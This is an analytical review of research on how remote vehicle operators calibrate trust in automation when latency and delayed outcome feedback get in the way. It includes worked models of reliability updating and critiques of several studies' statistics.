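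Only three of the 88 uninformed drivers said they had noticed a change in delay, and two of them raced cars online. Others complained of stiff brakes or oversensitive steering. Drivers whose latency was highest at the end tended to say they were getting tired, while those whose latency fell from lap to lap tended to credit their own learning. Both guesses were sensible, because by the last lap every driver was more tired and more practised, whatever the latency.

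The drivers who were informed about the latency described adapting to it, for instance by driving more defensively, but they drove only about as well as the uninformed drivers.

In a fourth experiment, 18 people in a laboratory drove a real vehicle on a test track 36 kilometres away. They followed a line, drove a slalom, reversed to a loading dock and parked. The lowest latency the equipment allowed was 155 milliseconds, and the researchers added 140 milliseconds on some laps and 340 on others. The drivers expected some delay but did not know that it varied. They too mentioned tiredness and sensitive steering, and some thought the wind had picked up at the track. Most noticed a change at the highest latency, 495 milliseconds, but one driver noticed no difference.

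Drivers who noticed the change without being told were more negative, and a few were almost hostile. Jernberg and Andersson conclude that operators need clear information about latency. That is good advice, but none of the 18 drivers on the track had been told about the latency, so the half-second delay itself may have irritated them. The evidence on blame also comes from drivers' comments, with no count of how many gave each explanation.

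A remote driver's reliance on automation could depend heavily on what the driver blames for poor performance. Delay on the link makes manual driving worse, but it does little harm to automation that senses and steers on board. Suppose a remote driver handles 90% of difficult junctions well over a good link and 75% over a bad one, while the automation handles 85% either way. The driver should hand over to the automation when the link gets worse. A driver who blames the link will see this. One who blames the brakes may think the automation will struggle with them too, and keep driving. A driver who blames tiredness may hand over for the wrong reason, and then keep relying on the automation after the link has recovered. These predictions follow from the reliance rule, but no one appears to have tested them on remote drivers.

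### Trust is mostly missing from the latency experiments

Most experiments on short delays record how people drive or how hard they find it. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) had 25 people drive a simulator that took 413 milliseconds at best to show the effect of a steering movement. The researchers then added 100 or 300 milliseconds and reduced the video quality. With 300 milliseconds added, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case at the better of the two reduced video qualities, but did not reliably do so at the worse one. Drivers reversed the steering wheel more often at the longer delay, which suggests they were making extra corrections. Crashes were about twice as frequent, but there were so few that this could easily be chance. The researchers also report that heart rate revealed strain before drivers reported it. This finding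 is hard to rely on because their published coefficients link a *better* picture to a faster pulse, while their text says the reverse.

*Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines passengers' trust. Six trained staff members remotely drove a simulated car for 51 passengers. Each passenger took one ride with a round-trip network delay under 50 milliseconds and another with an average delay of 300 milliseconds, irregular timing and some lost data. Another car cut in during both rides.

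With the poor connection, large steering inputs rose from 55% to 76%, a sign of over-correction. The operators' gaze widened as the other car cut in and narrowed afterwards, whereas with the good connection it widened afterwards. The researchers began with 1,422 measurements, about 71 of which would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone. The steering difference also passes a much stricter test, but the gaze differences do not. Only six people did the driving.

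The researchers recorded the passengers' heartbeats and eye movements, found signs of stress when the car swerved, and interpreted them as falling trust. A swerve can frighten passengers without reducing their trust in the service, so asking them to rate their trust would have helped. The passengers also felt the car move, unlike a remote operator.

| Study | People at the controls | Round-trip delay | What the researchers measured | Operators' trust |
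|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCandlish | 3 | 0 to 12.8 seconds | Time, commands, errors | Informal remarks only |
| Black | 3 | 0 or 3.5 seconds | Time, number of waits | No |
| Cardinaels and colleagues | 24 | 2.56 seconds | Time, pauses, workload | No |
| Jernberg and Andersson | 114 in simulators, 18 with a real vehicle | 74 to 495 milliseconds | Driving, sense of control, workload, explanations | Asked about automated vehicles in general; no answers reported |
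| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | 25 | About 410 to 700 milliseconds | Driving, gaze, heart rate, workload | No |
| Han and colleagues | 6 | Under 50 or about 300 milliseconds | Steering, gaze, passengers' stress | No |

In interviews published in 2023, researchers asked 13 experienced operators of remote arms, from nuclear maintenance, surgery, underwater work and bomb disposal, what makes them trust their equipment. The top requirement was a thorough engineering understanding of what the system can and can't do, except among the surgeons, who were more willing to leave the engineering to the manufacturer. Understanding also came first for the British railway signallers, who work with quite different automation.

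Operators' attitudes to delay depended on how serious a mistake would be. One underwater team had a fault that delayed its arm by a variable 2 seconds, but its operators got used to this and went on replacing components and joining connectors. Some of the nuclear and surgical operators said they would refuse to use a delayed system because they could not be confident that it would behave as expected. These are experts' accounts of what they need, and nobody measured the underwater team's trust before and after the fault.

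### From steering to supervising

As the delay grows, the operator spends a larger share of the task waiting, and routines that run on board the vehicle can reduce the number of waits. Suppose a task requires 12 waits under manual control and 4 with automatic routines, but the routines add 40 seconds of working time. Because they save 8 waits, the routines finish the task sooner when each wait lasts more than 5 seconds.

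Some events are also too quick for a remote operator to react to. When a bomb-disposal robot pulls open a car door, its grip can slip in less than a second. With a delay of one or two seconds, the operator sees the slip only after it has happened. Either an onboard system has to react, or the operator has to choose a method that doesn't require a quick reaction. One team, for example, taped a crowbar to the robot and used it to hook the door open.

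Cardinaels and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that direct control becomes fragile at delays of 2 to 10 seconds, and that operators then depend more on forecasts or supervision. One of the underwater experts described delays of up to a minute over an acoustic link, and used the link only for safety checks and high-level commands.

The change can also leave operators with fewer results to learn from. An operator who makes 12 movements by hand sees the result of each, but one who starts an automatic routine may see only the final result.

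McCandlish ran an early test of this arrangement. He gave two operators three routines, for picking up the block, finding the hole, and lowering and releasing it. With a delay of 12.8 seconds, the routines cut the average number of commands from about 30 to 21 for one operator and from 24 to 16 for the other. Both found the work much easier, but neither clearly saved time. The first took 207 seconds with the routines and 210 without them in a later set of runs, and the second took 286 with them and 230 without. They still waited to see what the routines had done. McCandlish noted that they wanted an occasional picture while a routine ran, to assure themselves that it was doing the right thing and not wasting time.

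The first operator objected to going back to working by hand at the long delay. He was just as fast without the routines, but he had 10 failed attempts while completing 10 runs, compared with 5 failed attempts when he used them. McCandlish found no significant difference in errors. The operator may simply have preferred the easier job, so his objection is weak evidence that he trusted the routines.

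Between steering and supervising there is *shared control*, in which a computer blends the person's command with the robot's. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, had 24 people guide a robot arm along a curve using this rule:

command = *γ* × robot's command + (1 − *γ*) × person's command

The robot's share, *γ*, was 0 or 0.2 in the low setting and 0.6 or 0.8 in the high one. It affected people's trust in the robot and how demanding they found the task. The experiment did not vary delay. The robot's command was always the exact point the arm should have been following, so the results can't show whether people would notice a robot that deserved less trust.

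Operators also get evidence about the automation by switching between the two kinds of control. Nguyen, Fidock and Ditchburn, in *The Role of Rejection within the Trust Calibration Process*, had 11 people monitor a vehicle in an Australian defence simulator while searching for supply drops. The vehicle followed a set route and got into difficulty at 12 places, such as a blocked road. Participants could then take over, drive around the obstacle and hand control back. They did not know that a trained person was driving the "robot" from another seat.

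The vehicle sometimes rejected participants' attempts to hand back control, usually because they had not fully cleared the obstacle. Most rejections came 5 to 20 minutes into a session of about 40 minutes. Participants learned from them, and one described driving on until the road was straight before trying again. Well into the later stages, participants who had many early rejections were still guessing at what the vehicle could handle, and they spent longer driving manually.

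A refusal could mean that the robot was unable to handle that stretch of road, or only that the participant had asked too soon. Participants who met many refusals tended to assume the robot was unable, and trusted it less for that task. Most wanted the screen to give a reason. Nguyen and colleagues gave participants a trust questionnaire before and after, but report only the interviews, not the scores, and with 11 people the pattern is only suggestive. The experiment also did not vary delay. Over a link with a 10-second round trip, a participant would wait at least 10 seconds to learn of each refusal, and would have to keep driving by hand in the meantime.

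## How operators learn reliability from outcomes that arrive late

The effect of late results on an operator's judgement depends on how people estimate reliability from a run of successes and failures. Psychologists have several rules to describe this process, and the expected harm from a delay differs between them.

Each task has a score *y*, which is 1 if the automation succeeds and 0 if it fails. The operator estimates the automation's reliability, the chance that it will succeed at the next task, and revises that estimate when a result arrives.

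### Three rules for revising an estimate

*Beta–Bernoulli updating* is the statistician's rule for a reliability that never changes. It only counts:

*p* = (*S*·*p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *p*₀ is the operator's estimate before any results, *c* is the number of successes so far and *f* is the number of failures. *S* is the weight of the first estimate, measured in results. An operator who starts at 80% with *S* = 10 and then sees 18 successes and 2 failures ends at (8 + 18)/30, or about 87%. The "Beta" in the name is a curve showing how likely each possible reliability is. It narrows as results accumulate, and *p* is its average.

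Because the rule uses only the number of successes and failures, the order and timing of the results don't affect the final estimate. The operator reaches 87% whether the 20 results come one by one or all together a month later, so a delay affects the estimate only until the results arrive. The estimate adjusts slowly when the vehicle's reliability changes. Suppose an operator starts at 90% with *S* = 10 and sees 45 successes in 50 tasks, and then the vehicle's reliability falls to 60%. On average, it takes another 120 results to bring the estimate down to 70%, because old results count as much as new ones.

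The *delta rule* lets old results fade:

*r* ← *r* + *α*(*y* − *r*)

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old estimate *r*. The bracketed term is the prediction error, and the learning rate *α* is the fraction of that error added to the estimate. With *α* = 0.1, a failure lowers an estimate of 90% to 81%, while a success raises it to 91%. Repeated updates produce a weighted average in which the latest result counts for 10% and the one ten results earlier counts for about 3.5%.

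A higher learning rate makes the reliability estimate adjust faster to real changes but also vary more by chance. If a vehicle's true success rate stays at 90%, the estimate is typically off by about 3 percentage points with *α* = 0.02, 7 with *α* = 0.1, and 15 with *α* = 0.4. However, an estimate with *α* = 0.02 needs about five times as many results to adjust to a real change as one with *α* = 0.1.

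The delta rule also gives more weight to results that arrive later. If a site visit in June shows whether a drone was right in April, the April result counts as the newest evidence and gets more weight than any result the operator learned in May. Beta–Bernoulli updating gives the same estimate regardless of the order in which results arrive.

The third rule runs two delta rules side by side, one slow and one fast. The operator normally uses the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, fitted this two-speed rule to people's judgements of an automated aid. In one group, the average values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 31 percentage points for the threshold. Someone with those values who starts with a reliability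 estimate of 90% is still at 87% after one failure, but drops to 38% after a second. One success then brings the gap between the two estimates back below the threshold, and the operator returns to 85%. These swings are a reasonable response to a vehicle that is usually steady and occasionally breaks.

### How people's estimates move when feedback is immediate

The judgements came from experiments that Hutchinson and colleagues published in 2022. University students classified ships on a map display into six types, with advice from the aid. They saw the right answer immediately after classifying a ship, and on the same screen estimated the chance that the aid would classify the next one correctly. The aid's reliability changed without warning, and for some students it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships.

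Estimates followed the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. They also changed sharply with the latest result. Strickland's team compared eight models using data from 240 students, and the two-speed rule fitted best in seven of the eight groups. The plain delta rule fitted almost as well, but it could not reproduce both the strong effect of the latest result and the slow drift over many ships.

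But the students varied widely. One model clearly fit best for 83% of them. Among these students, Beta–Bernoulli updating fit best for at most 9% of any group, while a model with no learning fit best for 7% to 47%, depending on the group. The 47% was in the group whose aid dropped from 90% to 70% reliability for 40 ships and then recovered. Some of these students may have missed the drop, and others may not have been trying. No student saw more than 160 ships. Strickland and colleagues suggest that experienced operators, who have seen far more, may leave their estimate alone until something notable happens. If so, the slow drift in the student data would be a poor guide to how experienced operators learn.

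*The Belief Update Gate* reanalyses a similar experiment, in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each of the 7,200 trials, participants immediately learned whether the AI was right, then reported how likely it was to be right in future. Their reported belief did not change in 67.3% of trials. Overall, reports moved about half as far as Beta–Bernoulli updating prescribes (a slope of 0.494, where 1 is a perfect match). When only the reports that changed were counted, the slope was 0.949.

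The second figure leaves out every trial on which people didn't respond, so it doesn't show that they learn almost perfectly whenever they make the effort. People can also change their belief without changing their report. Someone at 90% who follows the delta rule with *α* = 0.02 should go up by 0.2 points after a success, and few people would move a slider for that. But some participants do seem to have missed real information. Those whose reports never moved in 30 trials stayed at an average error of 29.5 percentage points, while everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 to 21.1.

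The rules above count all successes equally. In the picture-recognition experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, people's trust also depended on the circumstances. They answered first on their own, then saw the aid's advice and gave a final answer, and learned immediately whether that answer was correct. When bad advice led someone to abandon a correct answer, trust fell by an average of 5.0 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.7 when the person ignored the advice and was right. The aid was equally wrong in both cases, so psychologists call this difference *outcome bias*.

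Correct advice also raised trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2 points), a *contrast effect*. The corresponding difference for bad advice could have been due to chance. Remote operators usually don't attempt the task themselves, so they have no answer of their own to compare with the automation's.

Trust fell about three times as far after bad advice as it rose after good advice. Researchers usually attribute this kind of difference to a special sensitivity to failure, but part of it could be arithmetic. A person at 75% who follows the plain delta rule also moves three times as far after a failure as after a success, because there is three times as much room below 75% as above it. If arithmetic were the whole explanation, the ratio should have been much larger for people who used a 90% reliable aid, whose trust ended at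 about 82, than for people who used a 70% reliable one, whose trust ended at about 57. The experiment found no clear effect of the aid's reliability on the size of the adjustments, so a real sensitivity to failure probably plays a part too.

None of these participants operated a remote vehicle, and all of them got feedback within seconds. Their data can suggest a learning rule, but the rule's implications for late feedback have to be calculated.

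### A worked example: the vehicle gets worse and the news is late

Suppose a vehicle's reliability falls from 90% to 60% without warning. The operator's estimate starts at 90% and follows the delta rule with *α* = 0.1. This rate is between the slow rates that Strickland's team found (0.01 to 0.04 on average, depending on the group) and the fast ones (0.11 to 0.44). The figures below are averages from a model, and no one has measured them in operators.

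At the first task after the change, the operator expects one failure in ten tasks but the vehicle produces four, so the operator overestimates the vehicle's reliability by 0.3. Each result that arrives removes a tenth of the remaining error on average, so the overestimates run 0.3, 0.27, 0.243 and so on, and add up to 0.3/0.1 = 3. This sum is the number of failures beyond those the operator expected.

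If each result arrives *d* tasks late, the estimate stays at 90% for *d* extra tasks, and each of them adds another 0.3:

unforeseen failures = 0.3 × (*d* + 1/*α*)

With a delay of 20 tasks, that makes 9 unforeseen failures.

If results arrive in batches of 20 and the change comes at the start of a batch, there are 20 × 0.3 = 6 unforeseen failures in the first batch. The operator then studies the 20 results one by one, which reduces the error to about 12% of its size (0.9²⁰). The second batch has about 0.7 unforeseen failures, and the total over all batches is about 6.8. This is less than with the steady 20-task delay because only the first result in a batch has to wait for the whole batch to finish. The total is highest when the change comes at the start of a batch, and otherwise lies between 5.3 and 6.8.

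In the last case, the operator hears only that 12 of the 20 tasks succeeded, and treats this as a single observation with *y* = 0.6. The estimate falls only from 90% to 87%. The error shrinks by a tenth per batch instead of per task, and the total is 6/0.1 = 60.

Under the reliance rule, these errors can delay the operator's switch to a better alternative. If the alternative, such as manual control, succeeds 70% of the time, the operator should stop using the vehicle as soon as it gets worse, but keeps using it until their estimate of its reliability drops below 70%. Until then, each task is 10 percentage points less likely to succeed than it would be with the alternative.

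| How results reach the operator | Unforeseen failures | Tasks until the estimate falls below 70% | Successes lost by relying too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, at once | 3 | 11 | 1.1 |
| One by one, 20 tasks late | 9 | 31 | 3.1 |
| In batches of 20, with every result studied | 6.8 | 20 | 2 |
| In batches of 20, each counted as one observation | 60 | 220 | 22 |

The 20-task delay adds 6 unforeseen failures whatever the learning rate. For a quick learner with *α* = 0.4, the total rises from 0.75 to 6.75, so the delay causes nearly all of the unforeseen failures. For a slow learner with *α* = 0.02, the total rises from 15 to 21. Giving each result more weight would help that operator more than receiving results sooner.

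A delay can do more harm when the change in reliability is temporary. In one of the ship experiments, the aid's reliability fell from 90% to 50% for 40 ships and then recovered. If the results had arrived 40 tasks late, the operator would still estimate its reliability at 90% throughout the drop. As the bad results came in over the next 40 tasks, the estimate would fall to about 51%, even though the automation was back at 90%. The operator would therefore rely on the automation during the drop and reject it after it recovered. Averaged over the whole period, these two errors would cancel, and the operator would look well calibrated.

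### Why condensing evidence can cost more than delaying it

A delay postpones the start of learning, but the operator's estimate then falls as fast as it would have with prompt results. An operator who counts each batch of results as one observation learns more slowly throughout. In the example, results would have to arrive 190 tasks late to do as much harm as batches of 20 counted as single observations.

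The summary "12 out of 20" still contains nearly all the useful information. An operator can recover it by giving the summary the weight of 20 results:

weight of a batch of *n* results = 1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ

For 20 results and *α* = 0.1, the weight is 0.88, which moves the estimate from 90% to about 64% in one step. An operator who adopts the latest batch's success rate as the new estimate does slightly better still in this example, with 6 unforeseen failures. When the vehicle's success rate is steady at 90%, that operator's estimate strays by about 7 points, no more than it would under the delta rule with *α* = 0.1.

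No one seems to have measured how much weight vehicle operators give a summary of outcomes, but there is some reason to expect they give it too little. In *The Belief Update Gate*, people were more likely to change their report when the feedback was further from what they believed. If an operator believes a vehicle is 90% reliable, a single failure is 90 points away from that belief, while a summary of 12 successes out of 20 is only 30 points away. The summary is much stronger evidence, but it could easily seem less surprising. A rover planner who reads one line about yesterday's drive is in a similar position.

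If operators follow the two-speed rule, reading the full log can cause a different problem, because their final estimate depends on the order of the outcomes. With the fitted values above, an operator who starts at 90% and reads a log of 18 successes and 2 failures would finish at 91% if the failures come first, but at 42% if they come last. With immediate feedback, such a low estimate would last only until the next success, but an operator who gets results in batches would carry it through the whole next mission. This too is a prediction from the model, but it would be easy to test by giving people the same log in two different orders.

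### When the news comes from a colleague

Operators also learn about a vehicle from each other, and a colleague may have seen results that haven't reached them yet. Yaohui Guo and X. Jessie Yang built a model of trust that can include this. Its basic version, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* briefly describes, treats trust as following a Beta distribution. It works like Beta–Bernoulli updating, except that successes and failures can have different weights:

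trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A success adds *w*ₛ to *a*, and a failure adds *w*_f to *b*, with both weights fitted to each person. The model reflects three patterns in the data: trust builds on its previous value, failures change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience. If failures weigh three times as much as successes, trust in a 90% reliable vehicle settles at 75%, regardless of how many results the person sees or how promptly they arrive. Because the 75% is a trust rating, the 15-point gap is not strictly a calibration error.

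Guo, Yang and Cong Shi later extended the model to teams, and tested it on pairs of people who worked with two drones. In the extended model, an operator's trust in a drone also shifts towards a teammate's. If the teammate trusts the drone less than the operator does, *b* grows:

increase in *b* = *k* × (trust in the teammate) × (own trust in the drone − teammate's trust in the drone)

Here *k* sets how strongly the operator responds to what others think. If the teammate trusts the drone more, *a* grows by a matching formula.

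Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator has *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, so trust is 90%. A colleague whose opinion the operator trusts at 0.8 has read the latest log and now trusts the drone at 60%. If *k* = 5, then *b* grows by 5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the operator's trust falls to 80% without the operator seeing a failure.

A colleague's opinion can make up for delayed feedback if the colleague is better informed. But the operator hears only the opinion, and the results behind it may be old. The formula also counts a repeated opinion as new evidence. If the colleague repeats the same opinion at the next two shift handovers, the formula lowers the operator's trust to 75% and then 71%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the drone. Whether real operators do the same is an open question. They would be less likely to if colleagues mentioned which missions their opinion was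 based on.

### What experiments with delayed feedback have found

The worked example assumes that operators know which task each late result belongs to and give it the same weight as one that arrives promptly. Research on delayed feedback in other settings is relevant to both assumptions.

Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, simulated decision-makers who divide resources among activities and learn from the payoff. They tested four learning methods, from simple trial and error to a sophisticated statistical method. All four found the best division when the decision-maker judged the length of the delay correctly, but learning was much slower and often ended at an inferior division when the decision-maker misjudged it.

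The 2002 conference paper *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback* simulates a factory manager who divides workers' time between production, maintenance and process improvement. Without delays, four learning methods reached between 94% and 100% of the best possible output on average. The researchers then made one activity take up to 16 periods to pay off, while the manager believed it paid off immediately. As the true delay grew, all four methods ended up below 74.5%, the average for a manager who picks a division at random and never changes it. Many of the simulated managers also stopped experimenting, because every small change they tried seemed to make things worse.

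These results support the example's prediction that a delay does limited harm if the operator understands it. A log with a time stamp on every task gives operators that understanding, and without one they may credit a result to the wrong decision. According to the 2002 paper, even a manager who judges the delay correctly is learning about an old policy, and may have changed policies since. Similarly, an operator who gets last week's results after engineers have updated the vehicle's software is learning about the old software.

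The second assumption looks weaker. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026), 226 people chose repeatedly between coloured boxes or patterns worth different numbers of points. Each choice earned points in two parts, one shown immediately and the other after the next choice. Both parts counted equally towards a payment at the end of the study, so people had no reason to prefer one to the other.

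Participants nevertheless gave the immediate part 2.4 times as much weight as the delayed part in the first study and 1.4 times as much in the second. In the first study, they chose correctly 88% of the time when the better option had the larger immediate part, but only 53% of the time when the worse option did. The bias grew with practice. The fitted learning rates were 0.27 for immediate and 0.14 for delayed information in the first study, and 0.23 and 0.18 in the second. For about half of the participants, a single learning rate fit at least as well as two, so the bias is far from universal.

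If late results roughly halve an operator's learning rate, as in the first study, the 20-task delay in the worked example leads to about 12 unforeseen failures instead of 9, still far fewer than the 60 from condensed batches. Inspection drones are more worrying, because the operator sees the landing at once but waits much longer for the inspection results. Cotet and colleagues' findings suggest that the operator could judge the whole system mostly by the landing. Their delay was a single trial, however, so it's hard to know how the bias would change over weeks.

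Poensgen (2019), summarising earlier research, notes that delayed feedback did not affect performance in learning tasks where each choice had only one result. *Instrumental learning in social interactions* describes an experiment in which delayed feedback shifted learning from one brain system to another. People with Parkinson's disease, which damages the first system, learned poorly from immediate feedback but normally from delayed feedback. Healthy participants remembered feedback events better when the feedback was delayed. The delays in such experiments last seconds, so they show only that learning doesn't need immediate feedback.

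Delay can also affect which options people learn about. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports an experiment with a simulated service firm in which longer delays pushed people towards strategies with quick returns, even when these were far from the best. Random variation in the results hurt learning only when delays were short. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* reports two experiments with a similar simulation, and their main result is the one in the title. A vehicle operator might similarly favour a survey mode whose quality shows on the live display over a better one that they can judge only after recovering the vehicle. Their estimate of the better mode might then stay wrong because they rarely use it.

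All of the formulas so far count tasks and ignore the clock, but memories fade with time. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, model reliance as a matter of remembering similar occasions. Their model is based on a drone search task, in which people chose between an automated assistant that pointed to the target instantly but was right only 70% of the time, and a human commander who was always right but took 5 seconds. The model stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. How easily the memory comes to mind depends on its activation:

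activation = log(sum of *t*⁻ᵈ over each time the person met that experience) + random noise

Here *t* is the time since each occasion. The exponent *d* sets how fast memories fade and is unrelated to the delay *d* above. With the commonly used value of 0.5, an occasion 24 hours ago contributes about a fifth as much as one an hour ago.

The model's internal estimate of the assistant's reliability resembled people's ratings. Unlike the delta rule, the model implies that when a remote operator studies twenty results in one sitting, they are all equally fresh and then fade from memory together until the next batch arrives. Two operators who have seen the same results could therefore differ in their estimates of reliability because one last read a log yesterday and the other a month ago. The experiment did not test gaps that long.

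*A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a remote operator's routine. In it, 53 people looked for soldiers in photographs with advice from an AI system, in five sessions of 30 images, two days apart. They got no feedback during a session. The next day, one group received their own scores and the AI's score for the whole session. A second group saw six of the 30 cases, with the right answers and an explanation of the AI's advice. The third group learned only how they ranked against other participants.

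The researchers used these data to predict each person's trust on a 7-point scale. Their best model explained about 70% of the variation, with a typical error of 0.65 points. A person's initial trust was by far the most useful predictor, and leaving it out of a nearly identical model reduced the explained variation from 70% to 52%. The predictions became very slightly better when the researchers left out the running comparison between the AI's errors and the participant's own, which the first group could work out from its feedback.

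This result is weak evidence that next-day scores barely affect trust, although the worked example predicts roughly that for people who count a whole session as one observation. Only a third of the design supplied the relevant comparison, and the model recorded it as zero for everyone else. No group got immediate feedback either, so the study can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of condensing 30 results into one score.

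## Tracing a late outcome to its cause

The learning rules above attribute every failure to the automation. But a mission can fail because of the operator's plan, the vehicle's decisions, a broken part, the weather or the link, and the operator may get only a single result after all of these have affected the mission. The *credit assignment problem* is the task of working out which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for an outcome. *Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2023) illustrates it with chess, where a player learns only at the end whether they have won and must then judge which moves mattered.

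An operator who counts failures correctly can still misjudge a vehicle's reliability by attributing them to the wrong cause. Suppose a vehicle fails on 4 of 20 dives, including all 3 for which the operator planned a bad route. If the operator blames the vehicle for all four failures, they will estimate its reliability at 80%, although it succeeded on 94% of the 17 dives with a good route.

### A vehicle lost under the ice

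On 16 February 2005 the British underwater vehicle Autosub2 failed to return from beneath the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. According to Griffiths and Trembanis, it was under 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the shelf's seaward edge. Nobody could recover it, so the board of inquiry had to work from a list of possible causes. The board concluded that a technical failure caused the loss, and considered a loss of power and an abort command equally likely. An abort typically makes a vehicle end its mission and float upwards, which is safe in open water but leaves it pinned under an ice shelf. The board thought the original fault most likely dated from manufacture or assembly.

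When several causes would each make a vehicle go missing, the operator can't tell from the loss alone which one occurred. Suppose that before a dive the operator puts the chance of a power failure at 4%, a false abort at 4% and a fatal mistake in the route at 2%, and that only one can happen at a time. After a loss, the chances become 40%, 40% and 20%. Each has risen tenfold, so their ratio is unchanged. After several more losses, the operator would know that the total risk is higher than 10%, but still not which cause to fix. To find that out, the operator needs evidence that would differ depending on the cause, such as a battery reading sent shortly before contact ended.

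An operator who misidentifies the cause of a problem may later rely on the vehicle inappropriately. For example, a remote driver might blame the brakes for a delay caused by a slow link. Similarly, an operator who trusts the whole vehicle less after a power failure may start overriding its navigation, even though the navigation worked.

How much a fault matters also depends on where it happens. Griffiths and Trembanis asked experts to review the fault history of the next vehicle, Autosub3, and judge how likely a loss would be in coastal water, in open water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. This lets a team learn from faults that the vehicle survived, but the lessons are only as reliable as the experts' judgement.

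### How people share out the blame

When the cause of an outcome isn't clear, people come up with one. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) had 22 people search a large room for imaginary gas leaks with the help of two wheeled robots, which experimenters secretly drove. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding to calls for three minutes, and a message on the participant's tablet warned of a possible communications problem.

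Those participants trusted the robots less than the others. Some attributed the same silence to a signal fault, some to the robots being busy with other tasks, and some to selfishness. Their ratings of the robots' integrity also worsened relative to the other group's, although a lost signal is not evidence about integrity. They were, however, in the room and could see the robots continuing their rounds, which must have looked a lot like being ignored. A remote operator would have even less information about the cause of a silence.

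People may also blame every decision equally. Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez tested this with 400 people, who searched an 11-by-11 grid for the most valuable of four targets. Each person played the same grid 40 times, and a round ended when they reached a target or after 31 steps. The researchers compared the participants with computer models that learned in different ways. One gave every step in a round the value of the target at the end. Others adjusted their estimates after each step, so that credit spread gradually back to earlier steps over many rounds.

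The researchers conclude that the equal-credit model matched people best, but their averages don't support this very well. On the easier grids, people who could see the whole grid found the best target in 71% of rounds, compared with 80% for the equal-credit model and 67% to 68% for the step-by-step models. People took the shortest route to it in 66% of rounds, and the equal-credit model did so in 14%. The evidence for equal credit comes mostly from the early rounds, when people were already doing fairly well and the step-by-step models were not, and it is weak evidence about how people assign blame.

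The effect of hiding the grid is easier to interpret. On the harder grids, people who could see the layout found the best target in 48% of rounds, compared with 24% for people who saw only their current square. An operator who follows a mission through occasional status messages is more like the second group. But rounds in this game lasted less than a minute, and everyone got 40 tries at the same grid. Over that many rounds, people can blame every decision in a bad round equally and still learn which ones were good, because good decisions also turn up in rounds that go well. A team that gets ten dives in a season, each on a different route, has much less chance of separating good decisions from bad ones this way.

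### Two advisers and one score

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) is the most direct study of how people assign blame among several automated systems. It analysed data from 26 video game players, who each commanded a simulated naval force in six games of up to seven minutes. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend and another recommended how many to send to attack, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. Aircraft lasted at most two minutes after launch and could not fly again, so the timing of each launch mattered.

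Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived, so this was the advice most worth overriding. The attack adviser favoured early attacks, but the timing of attacks affected the score less.

After a bad game, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next one but defended the same way. After a good game, they were more likely to keep their timing. Parakh and Feigh report a significant interaction between the result and the timing of attacks (χ²(1) = 9.18, p = 0.002). They conclude that players struggled to find the decision that had hurt them and corrected a less important one, in effect blaming the wrong adviser. Players also moved towards more defensive strategies after very bad games than after very good ones (p = 0.043), but this difference was not significant under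 a looser definition of good and bad (p = 0.135).

The χ² test is weaker evidence of misplaced blame than it looks. The published coefficients imply that it covers 27 pairs of consecutive games:

| Timing of attacks in the first game | First game went badly | First game went well |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 11 | 4 |
| Late | 2 | 10 |

These four counts give a χ² of 9.18 without any information about what the players did in the second game. So the test appears to show that early attacks were associated with bad results, not that bad results made players change their timing. If early attacks did go badly, it was reasonable to try attacking later next time. Game difficulty could also explain the pattern, because harder games produced lower scores.

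The experiment can't show that delay caused the problem either, since no group got immediate feedback on each decision. The feedback also wasn't entirely delayed, because the screen showed a running score during play. Parakh and Feigh devised the strategy labels and identified the best strategy from the scores, and they acknowledge that they have no proof it was optimal. The players rated their trust in each adviser after every game, but the analysis leaves these ratings out, so it is unknown whether they trusted the attack adviser less after a bad game.

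### Acting again before the first action has taken effect

Players of the naval game saw the result of one game before they started the next, but operators often have to act again before they see the effects of their earlier actions. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this since the 1980s under the name *dynamic decision making*. In Berndt Brehmer's experiments, people directed simulated crews against a spreading forest fire, and did much worse when the crews' reports came late. In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), people managed a simulated stock of goods and performed worse as the delays grew.

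People in these experiments often forget about actions already under way. A manager orders goods, sees that the shelf is still empty and orders again. When both deliveries arrive, the manager has far too much stock and may well blame the customers. A remote driver on a slow link who overshoots a turn makes much the same mistake, and may blame the vehicle.

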